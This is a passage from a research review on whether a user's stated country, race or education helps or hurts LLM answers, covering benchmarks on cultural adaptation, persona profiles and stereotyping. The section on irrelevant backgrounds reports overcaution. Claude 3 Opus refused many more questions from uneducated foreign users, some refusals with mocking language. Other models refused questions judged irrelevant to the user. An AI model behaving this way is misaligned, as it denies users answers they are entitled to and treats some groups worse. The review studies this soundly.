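| Language of the conversation | Score from the chat alone (1–5) | Gain in score with full context | Gain in share with no violation |
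|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.26 | 0.08 points | 5.3 percentage points |
| Language of the region | 4.31 | 0.18 points | 5.6 percentage points |
| Both | 4.28 | 0.13 points | 5.5 percentage points |

The 0.13 is a difference on the five-point scale, although the study's main text labels it as percentage points. With only the chat, GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 points below a perfect score, and full context closed about 18 percent of that gap. The relative effect on violations was larger, with the share of conversations containing one falling by nearly half, from 12.3 percent to about 6.8 percent. Knowing the constraints in advance seems to have prevented particular mistakes more than it improved the advice overall.

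These gains may look like the most that perfect context could add, because the prompt included the criteria for marking the answer and so gave the assistant more information than any user or local source could. On that reading, a user's one-line statement of their background should add less than 0.13 points.

But the comparison was designed to produce good training conversations, not to measure the value of context, and the full-context prompt changed other things too. It told the assistant to talk like a knowledgeable friend, to avoid inventing prices, laws and phone numbers, to warn explicitly about certain risks, and to consider opening with a question about family customs or religious observance. Any of these instructions could raise a score even without information about the user's identity or the taboos. The prompt also limited the assistant by forbidding it to mention the user's religion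 or location unless the user had already done so.

The other version also included some context, since the user had revealed a good deal by the end of most conversations, as the father did with the incense. The gain therefore comes from knowing everything at the start instead of picking up hints along the way, and it should be smaller than the gain over knowing nothing.

GPT-5 mini also had less room to improve than other models. It already had the highest score of the 18, and two thirds of its conversations had earned the top mark for harmlessness. A model like Mistral Small, which broke a rule in nearly a third of its conversations, might gain much more from the same information, or might fail to use it. Tan and colleagues ran the comparison only on GPT-5 mini.

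Its high starting score may partly reflect gaps in cultural knowledge shared by the assistant and the test. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios and their hidden criteria with the help of reference texts. If a custom is absent from both those texts and the model's knowledge, it is unlikely to appear in the test. The assistant then loses no marks for missing it, and can score well despite thin knowledge of the culture.

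The judge adds more uncertainty because its harmlessness ratings were 0.17 points more lenient than the human annotators', a gap larger than the whole gain from full context. A constant error would cancel out when comparing the two versions, but the full-context prompt changed the style of the replies, and the judge's error might depend on style. The annotators rated only full-context conversations, so their ratings cannot confirm that people would see an improvement.

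The figure of 0.13 is therefore not a reliable upper limit. It could overstate what ordinary context adds, because the assistant had the marking criteria, or understate it, because the chat already contained so much. By its own grading, GPT-5 mini still broke a taboo or safety rule in roughly 7 percent of conversations, even though it had been given the taboos and rules. Some of these violations may be doubtful calls, like the one about the tuak, but in others the model probably failed to apply what it had been told.

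Training on the full-context conversations helped only a little. Tan and colleagues trained two small open models on 27,860 of these conversations that had perfect scores, and the models then had to work from the chat alone. Scores rose by 0.07 points in English and 0.09 in regional languages for the first model, and by 0.05 and 0.03 for the second. In English, the first model's helpfulness score rose by 0.36, but its honesty score fell by 0.11.

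### Whether asking would have helped

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unprompted. Conversations of several turns would be a good way to measure how much this hurts their performance, but *CultureConverse* doesn't measure it. It has no version in which the assistant is required to ask questions or forbidden to, and its scores do not separate what the assistant learned by asking from what the user volunteered. The rules for writing scenarios allow at most one success condition per stage to depend on a question, so an assistant can meet most of them with good direct advice. In the dinner scenario, asking outright about the guest's religion counts as a failure, while asking about food restrictions counts as a success. This distinction is sensible, but it means that counting questions would not have measured success either.

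Simulated users are also easier to question than people are, because the prompt tells them to answer any question from the assistant before asking anything else. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much such cooperation matters by having 451 people and 31 simulated users do the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, who gave more details at the start and complained less when things went wrong. GPT-5 mini, one of the simulators, scored 71.5 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, compared with 92.7 between groups of people.

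*CultureConverse* tries to correct for this with staged disclosure and short, casual messages, which may help. But when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their own findings about how people behave, its overall resemblance to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a subset of tasks. Some traits became more human and others less. Simulated users may also be too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that when a particular person loses interest, the simulation of that person fails to reproduce it. For example, a simulated parent will probably send a third message after an assistant has misread their customs twice, when a real parent might close the window.

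The error varies between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among people aged 18 to 34, the assistant's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 13.0 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians. Simulation sometimes overestimated the assistant's success rate and sometimes underestimated it. Neither study recruited participants in East or Southeast Asia, where the size of the error is unknown.

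### Where the hidden rules come from

The scenarios draw on 180,992 passages from Wikipedia and 962 taboos collected from public guides and archives, including the Cultural Atlas. The Wikipedia coverage is very uneven, with 56,898 passages about Japan and 1,380 about Brunei. The taboo list is more balanced, with 136 entries for Japan and 52 for Brunei, but some of its entries are advice for visitors. One entry for Brunei, taken from an American government guide for business travellers, is a warning not to expect restaurants to serve alcohol, which a Bruneian would probably already know.

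## Telling the assistant where one comes from: whether the answer improves

A user can also say where they are from without being asked, by starting a request with "I am from Indonesia". If the user wants a schedule for a party, the assistant may produce one that suits an Indonesian party, or it may ignore the fact and give the schedule it would have given anyone. If the question is unrelated to Indonesia, such as how the water cycle works, the fact may make the answer worse.

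### Recognising the country and using it

Miao and colleagues built a dataset called CAPRI to test separately whether a model recognises a user's country and whether it acts on that knowledge. It contains 4,992 conversations between a chatbot and users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The main test uses 3,672 of the conversations. The model passes if it answers in the units of the user's country, such as Fahrenheit for an American and Celsius for a French user, even if the number is wrong.

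Each conversation has six versions that reveal increasingly more about the user. The first is the question alone, and the second adds a conversation without local cues. The next three contain one or two indirect cues, such as a thermometer bought from the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format. In the last, the user says "I am from France". Two indirect cues are usually enough to infer the right units, since people who had lived in the countries chose them correctly 91 percent of the time when they took the chatbot's role.

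The researchers asked models from four families to name the user's country and, separately, to answer the question. The models named the country correctly about 80 percent of the time after one indirect cue and almost always after two. Their choice of units started at 30 to 60 percent correct and improved much more slowly. Stating the country explicitly left no doubt about it and narrowed the gap between naming the country and choosing its units for every family except Llama, whose 11-billion-parameter model seemed unable to connect a country with its units.

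So models often failed to use a fact they had recognised, even though the prompt told them to answer in line with the user's background (it did not tell them to work out that background first). Few users would think to ask for answers that fit their background, so in ordinary use a model may fail to use a stated country more often.

Telling the model to infer the background before answering largely closed the gap for the larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Letting a model reason without that instruction helped less. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models fell short even with the instruction. The larger models' problem was therefore mostly in connecting two pieces of knowledge they already had.

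Without cues, models leaned towards metric units but gave prices in dollars. A system that always did this, regardless of the user, would pass most of the test, so a correct unit is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. That system's score can be calculated from the dataset's conversation counts.

| Quantity | Conversations | Right with a fixed answer (metric units, or dollars for prices) |
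|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 990 | 90% |
| Distance | 864 | 89% |
| Speed | 540 | 80% |
| Room size | 648 | 89% |
| Price | 630 | 10% |
| All | 3,672 | 74% |

A French user who states their country therefore benefits mainly on prices, where the assistant's default is American. The assistant would probably have given them temperatures in Celsius anyway.

### Why units are a favourable case

Miao and colleagues chose units because each country has a standard, so every question has a correct answer. A French user is very unlikely to want Fahrenheit, whereas an Indonesian parent may well want the gifts opened at the door. Units also appear in textbooks, shops and weather reports, so even a model with little knowledge of a country's customs has probably seen its currency and temperature scale. In the earlier formula, the knowledge part is nearly complete, and the test measures whether the model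 combines it with the user's background.

The choice of countries also helps, since plenty of text exists about most of the ten and none is in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. The conversations are in English, but in a small trial with translations, models still chose the wrong units too often even though the language indicated the country.

CAPRI also includes questions without a national standard, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening" and whether a quantity is "few" or "some". Adding "I am from" and a country changed 2.6 percent of these answers from the largest Qwen model, 7.3 percent from the largest Gemma model and 8.6 percent from Gemini. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the questions have no correct answers and countries may differ little on them. But words for times of day are more like customs than temperature units are, and stating a country had little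 effect on these answers.

A model can be told a user's country and still have little information about it to draw on. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on facts about Nigeria and other countries. Even in English, accuracy was about 30 points lower for Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá, a major Nigerian language, lowered accuracy by another 9 points on Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on British and American ones, where it had started higher. Nigerian users who name their country make clear where they are, but this does not close the 30-point gap. Questions about customs are probably no easier, since many answers in Arif and colleagues' scenarios were still wrong when the country was named.

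### Who gains from a profile

CAPRI's averages don't show whether some groups gain more than others from stating their background. The closest evidence comes from experiments that put a profile, a list of a person's demographic attributes, in the prompt. Most of these experiments use race, gender, age and education rather than nationality, and they ask the model to judge a text as a member of the group would. This differs from helping a member of the group, but both tasks require the model to relate a demographic label to what people think.

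Early results were encouraging on average but varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, gave profiles to 17 models and had them label texts for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance. Accuracy rose by up to 8 points. The gains were smaller when the models had to predict each rater's labels from that person's real profile. InstructGPT, for example, went from 43 to 44 percent on toxicity and from 34 to 37 percent on sentiment. Profiles changed many labels, in one extreme case more than 80 percent of a model's answers on a dataset, but no text's label changed in every model.

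*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) examined which groups benefit when a model is given a profile. The researchers used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had scored the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. They had 23 open-weight models judge the same texts with and without a profile, and compared each model's probability distribution over the five points with the distribution of ratings from the matching group.

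Their score measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. If P₁ to P₄ are the model's cumulative shares at each of the first four points and Q₁ to Q₄ are the group's, then:

s = 1 − (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|) / 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two are at opposite ends of the scale. The effect of a profile is the score with it minus the score without it.

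In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale, where 1 meant "not offensive at all". Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups have the same average, so comparing averages would not show the difference between them. Adding the profile "man" raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.76 to 0.91. Adding "woman" raised it only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model put 84 percent of its probability on 1 and almost none on 5.

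Over the whole dataset, models given no profile matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding profiles barely changed the average score of the instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as assistants, but that average combined gains for White people and men with losses for Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss, 0.033, was for Black raters, which means that models told to answer as a Black person matched Black people's ratings less closely than models told nothing.

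The losses were concentrated in judgments of offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters. That is equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the model's probability one step further from their ratings. For Black women, the score fell by 0.087. Politeness scores did not fall for any minority profile.

The researchers compared how far each group's ratings really differed from the overall average with how far the profile moved the models.

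| Profile | Group's real difference in offensiveness ratings (scale from 0 to 1) | Average shift that the profile caused in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models treated women as more easily offended. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

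Some of the gains had little to do with the groups either. Models without a profile rated the emails as much less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the models' ratings. This brought them closer to the human ratings, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction that the group differed. A better score after a user states their background may therefore come from correcting a general error, which the developer could have fixed for everyone.

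Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but they gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did (the correlation between size and gain was 0.016). Training made more difference than size. Before instruction tuning, profiles helped every group on average, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be a source of the uneven effect. Mor-Lan and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggested that it may also contribute to the US default.

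These results don't establish that "I am from Ethiopia" would make an answer worse. Each text had about six ratings on average, so a group's figures often rest on very few people per text, although the main pattern held up in the researchers' checks. The groups also don't correspond to countries. But the results do show that a label doesn't always move a model in the right direction. Whether it does depends on what the model associates with the label, and for an underrepresented culture those associations come from little text, much of it probably written by outsiders.

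### The same identity, given in different ways

When an assistant seems to adapt to a person, it may often be reacting to how the prompt conveys that person's identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts in which American users asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They selected questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss.

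The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways: a first name, African American dialect, an earlier chat with a real user of that race, or an explicit note such as "User is a Black male". For each prompt, they measured how much adding the cue changed the answers of GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. If the models were responding to race itself, all the cues for Black users should have changed the answers in similar ways.

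The shifts agreed only partly across types of cue. Shifts caused by names and by explicit notes had a correlation of about 0.84, but shifts caused by dialect correlated with the others at only about 0.49. When the type of cue stayed the same and the race changed, the correlation was about 0.98. This is partly good news, since race should not matter to these questions, but it also means that the form of the cue had more influence than the identity it was supposed to convey.

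The choice of cue could even reverse a conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least two cues led to opposite, statistically clear conclusions about whether Black or White users got more favourable advice. An audit that used a single cue would have got the direction of bias wrong, judged by the majority of cues, in about a third of cases.

The models recognised explicit notes far more easily than any other cue. GPT-5.2 identified Black users from these notes 99 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent from dialect, 9 to 36 percent from names and less than 2 percent from earlier chats. The indirect cues in CAPRI worked much better because a national shop or phone format points to one country. Users who want an assistant to consider their background are therefore safer stating it than relying on their name or way of writing. But the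 study covers race and gender in the United States, and the models could answer only with yes, no or a number, so the effects may differ in size for nationality or in longer replies.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) did test nationality, in questions about international political conflicts. Stating a nationality changed the answers, but usually without favouring either side. The model with the clearest effect, Qwen3.5-397B, moved towards the user's country in 21 percent of comparisons and away from it in 9 percent. Some of the change may come just from adding a sentence to the prompt, since any new wording can change a model's reply. It is reassuring here that most answers did not lean towards the user, because the facts of a war should not depend on the user's nationality. A test that counts every change in the answer as successful adaptation would wrongly give models credit for leaning towards the user.

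### When the background has nothing to do with the question

The best-known evidence that disclosure can do harm is now mainly of historical interest. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. Of these, 1,000 came from SciQ, a set of school science questions, and the rest from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, none of which affects the right answer.

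One biography introduced Alexei, a fisherman from a small Russian village with little schooling and imperfect English. Claude refused to answer 10.9 percent of the questions from uneducated foreign users like him, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography, while GPT-4 refused almost nobody. For example, Claude would not tell one such user which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, although it gave the answer (nuclear) when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of those to less educated users.

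Alexei's biography combines origin with poor English and little schooling, so we can't tell from it which of these made the answers worse. The researchers also wrote biographies in nearly identical language, varying only the country and the level of education. With these, accuracy on the science questions was as follows:

| Model | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
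|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

The biographies affected the three models differently. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Claude was about as accurate for the educated Iranian as for the educated American, but its accuracy fell by 26 points for the uneducated Iranian. Llama did worse with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the educated Iranian, which suggests that the extra text itself interfered with its answers. The claim that users from outside the United States get worse answers therefore rests largely on Claude's results and, in this comparison, on a user who was both Iranian and uneducated.

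In another part of the study, the researchers adapted real biographies of doctoral students. Claude scored lower with the Iranian students' biographies than with no biography, but on TruthfulQA it scored higher with the Chinese students' biographies. The students' country had almost no effect on GPT-4's and Llama's scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated may be caricatures and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way before a quiz question. Some of Claude's replies also imitated the speech of the person in the biography, as if the description were a role to play.

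Poole-Dayan and colleagues published a version of the work in conference proceedings in March 2026. Its abstract still calls the three models state-of-the-art, but they date from 2023 or 2024, so tests of newer models are needed to show whether the problem persists.

### What newer models do

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They added self-descriptions to factual questions from five datasets and tested six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Many descriptions had nothing to do with the question. In one example, an aspiring shipbroker asked where a German doctor had studied. On yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, unrelated descriptions cut the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet from 40 to 18 percent. Newer models lost less accuracy, with Llama 4 falling from 49 to 45 percent and DeepSeek-R1 from 45 to 42.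 On trivia questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored exactly the same with and without a description.

The researchers then examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, a model said it didn't know the answer to a question it could answer without the description. In 206, a model refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. For instance, when a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, a model replied that the question had nothing to do with the user's background.

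Descriptions that matched the question sometimes helped. On the medical questions, they raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 40 to 48 percent. If matching descriptions help and mismatched ones hurt, stating a country could improve an answer about local holidays and worsen one about chemistry. But Akpinar and colleagues mostly varied occupations and interests rather than countries, so their experiment doesn't establish how much stating a country alone matters.

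Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, did include a nationality. They had two open-weight models complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics for users who described themselves as White, Black or Singaporean. Compared with "White", "Black" raised the refusal rate of Gemma 3 12B by 7.5 percentage points, while "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8. The other model, Qwen 3 VL 8B, never refused. Most refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals on policy grounds. So stating a foreign origin does not always raise refusals, although Singapore is a wealthy country with a lot of English text about it and may not be typical.

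A model that gives a worse answer after a user discloses their identity may still contain the right one. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the TruthfulQA questions with 18 user identities. Accuracy varied with the identity, but the researchers could read the correct answer from the model's internal activity about equally well for every identity.

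The older study's finding about English proficiency has more recent support. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models versions of real writing requests at different levels of fluency, and response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. A user's fluency can therefore affect the response even if they state nothing about themselves, and stating their country wouldn't necessarily help.

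These studies support a narrower conclusion than the 2024 paper did. Irrelevant personal details can still lower answer quality, though newer models are generally less affected. None of the studies repeats the matched comparison of countries and education on a leading 2026 model, so the large penalty for the uneducated Iranian user found in Claude 3 Opus may not apply to current assistants.

### Using the fact only where it matters

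Developers can tell a model to focus on the question. When Akpinar and colleagues instructed models to be objective question-answering assistants, unrelated descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on one set of factual questions by 0.3 percent instead of 22 percent. Claude 3 Sonnet still lost more than half its accuracy on the same questions.

That instruction conflicts with the one that helped in CAPRI, where models did better when they first considered who the user was. Thinking about the user's country improves an answer about prices but can only distract from one about the hovercraft. An assistant therefore has to decide whether the background matters before deciding how to use it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* proposes retrieving the content without regard to identity and then adapting the presentation to the user. This suits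 science questions, but the content of the party schedule depends on the country, and changing only the presentation would leave the gift opening in it.

The problem grows when an assistant remembers the user's country and adds it to every request. Let w be the share of requests in which the country matters, g the average gain on those requests and h the average loss on the others. Remembering the country improves the average answer only if:

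wg > (1 − w)h

In the invented example from earlier, stating a background gained the Indonesian user 45 points and a user from a well-documented culture 81. Suppose that the country matters in one request in ten and that mentioning it loses each user 5 points in each of the other nine. On average, the Indonesian user's gains and losses cancel out at 4.5 points per request, while the other user comes out 3.6 points ahead. With a model that isn't distracted by irrelevant details, this loss is close to zero and both users benefit. Otherwise, the Indonesian user does better to mention the country only when it matters, which means working out each time whether the assistant needs to know.

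## When a stated identity is answered with a group average

An assistant can take a user's country into account when it matters to the request and still get the user wrong, as with the Indonesian child who wants to open the gifts at the door. A plan that saves the gifts for later would suit most Indonesian families, so it would count as an improvement in a test that averages over many users.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and had seven models answer 55 of its questions, such as how important friends are and how much confidence one has in elections. In the first condition, the models had no information about the person. In the second, the prompt contained a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, social class, continent and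 immigration status. In the third, they replaced the profile with a dialogue in which a simulated version of the person asked a chatbot for career or investment advice and mentioned personal details along the way.

For each of the 1,000 people, the researchers correlated each model's 55 answers with the person's own, then averaged the correlations. A high correlation means the model's answers rise and fall with the person's from question to question. It doesn't show whether the model has captured what is distinctive about the person, so the researchers added a second measure.

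### How the average can improve while one person loses

Suppose five people from the same group answer a question on a ten-point scale with 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the median is 5. One model answers 8 for everybody. Another has learned what is typical of the group and answers 5 for everybody.

| Person's real answer | Error of the model that answers 8 | Error of the model that answers 5 |
|---|---|---|
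| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The second model is clearly better on average, and four of the five people benefit from the change. But the error for the person who answered 9 rises from 1 to 4.

Zhong and colleagues' second measure, the homogenization rate, is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than their own answers are. Each group consists of people who share one attribute, such as an age band or a continent, and its centre is the group's median answer to each question. In the toy case, the model's answer of 5 is closer to the centre than every person's answer except one, which is already at the centre, so the rate is 80 percent. If another randomly chosen member of the group answered in a person's place, that answer would be closer to the centre about half the time, so the researchers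 use 50 percent as the human baseline.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, profile | Correlation, dialogue (career / investment) | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.50 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
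| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised the correlation in five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27, and the models that started lowest gained the most. In those five models, the homogenization rate with a profile was also above the baseline. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing each individual with a typical member of their group, and call this "alignment by stereotyping".

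GPT-5.1's answers had a correlation of 0.58 with people's own before it was given any information about them. People everywhere share many values, so a single set of sensible answers fits most of them fairly well. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that studies that correlate across questions for each person report much higher figures than studies that correlate across people for each question. The second method better tests whether a model can tell people apart.

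### Moving away from the centre

When the models were given a dialogue instead of a profile, the homogenization rate fell in all seven, from 80.8 to 32.4 percent in GPT-5.1. This drop may not mean that dialogue gives users better answers, because bad answers can also produce a low rate. In the toy case, the model that answers 8 for everybody has a rate of only 20 percent, because only the person at 9 is further from the centre than 8.

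Homogenization fell most in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but with a dialogue both matched people's real answers less well than with no information. The dialogues moved their answers away from the group's centre but, on average, no closer to the person's own answers. Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, and three of the four gave answers further from the centre than with a profile. That test measured only distance from the centre, so it can't show whether the answers suited those people better.

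The researchers think a profile is a compact label that calls up a prototype, while a conversation supplies individual detail that overrides it. Some of their evidence fits this. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was still above 80 percent after one or three turns of dialogue and fell to 24 percent only after all five. Most of the demographic facts came out in the first turn, so the later turns must have made the difference. But a conversation about bookkeeping certificates reveals little about whether someone trusts elections, and the extra text may have just made the answers more erratic. In Qwen2.5 72B, five turns barely changed the rate.

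The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their form. With a profile, the model was told to tailor its answer to the user's situation, while with a dialogue it was told to adopt the user's perspective and answer as if it were the user. The published example of a dialogue mentions Serbia, but the matching profile lists only Europe. One published reply from the profile condition also mentions Serbia, so it isn't entirely clear what information the models were given. In any case, continent is a very coarse stand-in for culture, since "Asia" covers both Indonesia and Japan.

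### When a central guess is the right one

Giving someone the typical answer for their group is stereotyping only if it ignores something else that is known about them. A forecaster who knows only that someone is a middle-aged European clerk should guess near the middle of that group, because a guess further out would be right for a few people and wrong for many more.

The objection can be made exact. Let H be a person's real answer to a question, m the average answer in their group, and F the best forecast that the profile allows, which is the average answer of people with exactly that profile. Averaged over the group (written E):

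E(H − m)² = E(F − m)² + E(H − F)²

The left side measures how far people's answers lie from the centre. The first term on the right measures how far the forecasts lie from the centre, and the second measures how far they lie from the actual answers. A forecast from a few demographic facts always has some error, so the forecasts must lie closer to the centre than people's answers do. Over 55 questions, this should hold for the great majority of people, and an ideal forecaster could easily have a higher homogenization rate than GPT-5.1. A forecaster that knew each person's answers would have a rate of zero, because its forecasts would lie as far from the centre as the answers themselves. Zhong and colleagues use medians rather than averages, which changes the details but probably not the direction of the effect.

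So a rate of 80.8 percent doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.1 did anything wrong. The researchers checked that group membership mattered by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate. In five models, the real groups gave a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones for all six attributes. But a sound forecaster would pass this test too, since it also uses group membership. Nor does the test show how much of the 80.8 percent depends on the groups, because people in different groups agree about so much that using the centre of a random group may give almost as high a rate.

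Their best reply to the objection is the result for Qwen2.5 7B. Giving the model a profile made its answers less accurate, yet 69 percent of people were further from the centre than the answers it gave for them. Sound inference from the profile would not have lowered accuracy. However, Qwen2.5 7B is a small, older model, and the larger Qwen model did become more accurate with a profile.

### Whether models make sound guesses

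Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, ran an experiment that comes closer to settling the matter. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, including the person's country and personal values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They also used the human data to estimate the average answer of people with a given profile, which is F in the equation.

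| | Best forecast from the profile | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers due to the profile (people's total variation = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The objection is partly right, because the profile accounts for only 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, so even the best forecast would match individuals poorly. But the models matched individuals less well than that forecast would have, and their answers varied with the profile 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as people's do. If people with some profile average half a point above everyone else, the best forecast for them is half a point higher, and the models tended to raise their answers by more than that.

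The models also gave some facts the wrong weight. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third of people's. Country accounted for less than it should have, which is a problem for users who state their country, because the models make too little use of it.

A model can also be wrong about what the group thinks. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models on two surveys of people in the United States. Each model received eight of a person's answers and a profile of 15 facts about them, then predicted their answers to other questions. The researchers checked whether the predictions reproduced the differences between groups that were clear in the real answers.

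On the survey about economic inequality, the typical model missed 55 percent of these differences. On both surveys, the differences its answers implied were about a fifth of the real size. Some were in the wrong direction. Roman Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so. A simple statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers and given the same information produced differences more than half the real size.

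The typical model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the differences in their attitudes. Customs are probably more like attitudes, because they don't follow from someone's income or age the way savings do.

This only appears to contradict Zhong and colleagues' finding that profiles made five of their seven models exaggerate the differences between groups, because the two studies measured those differences in different ways. Zhong and colleagues measured only how far apart the groups were, so a reversed difference still counted as a difference, while Wang, Shan and Ku took direction into account. A model can therefore separate two groups widely and still be wrong about both, much as the models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study treated women as more easily offended when their real ratings were about average.

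An assistant that answers with a group average may therefore get that average wrong. These surveys cover Europe and the United States, which models have plenty of text about. Models' estimates are likely to be worse for underrepresented cultures.

### When the model knows more about the person

Stereotyping is clearest when a model has personal information and gives it too little weight. Peng and colleagues gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking and economic preferences, and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 when the model had only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when it had no personal information. The personal answers did help the model tell people apart a little, raising the correlation across people from 0.145 with demographics alone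 to 0.197.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more encouraging study, in which simulations built from interviews reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on a large American social survey, compared with 0.74 for simulations built from demographics. Peng and colleagues note that the data from a similar interview study are not public, and that it is unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

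To find out which information models rely on, Wang, Shan and Ku paired each person's eight answers with a stranger's profile. People with incomes of $100,000 or more were actually 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the typical model's predictions, the researchers found a 51-point difference when they grouped people by the income in the stranger's profile, but a 2-point difference when they grouped them by their own income.

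Any forecaster that relies on a false profile will make errors, and the statistical model did too. But on the inequality survey it still reproduced 27 percent of the real differences between groups in people's own answers, compared with 12 percent for the typical language model. It had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to real answers to each question. On the national identity survey, the gap was small, at 15 percent against 12 percent.

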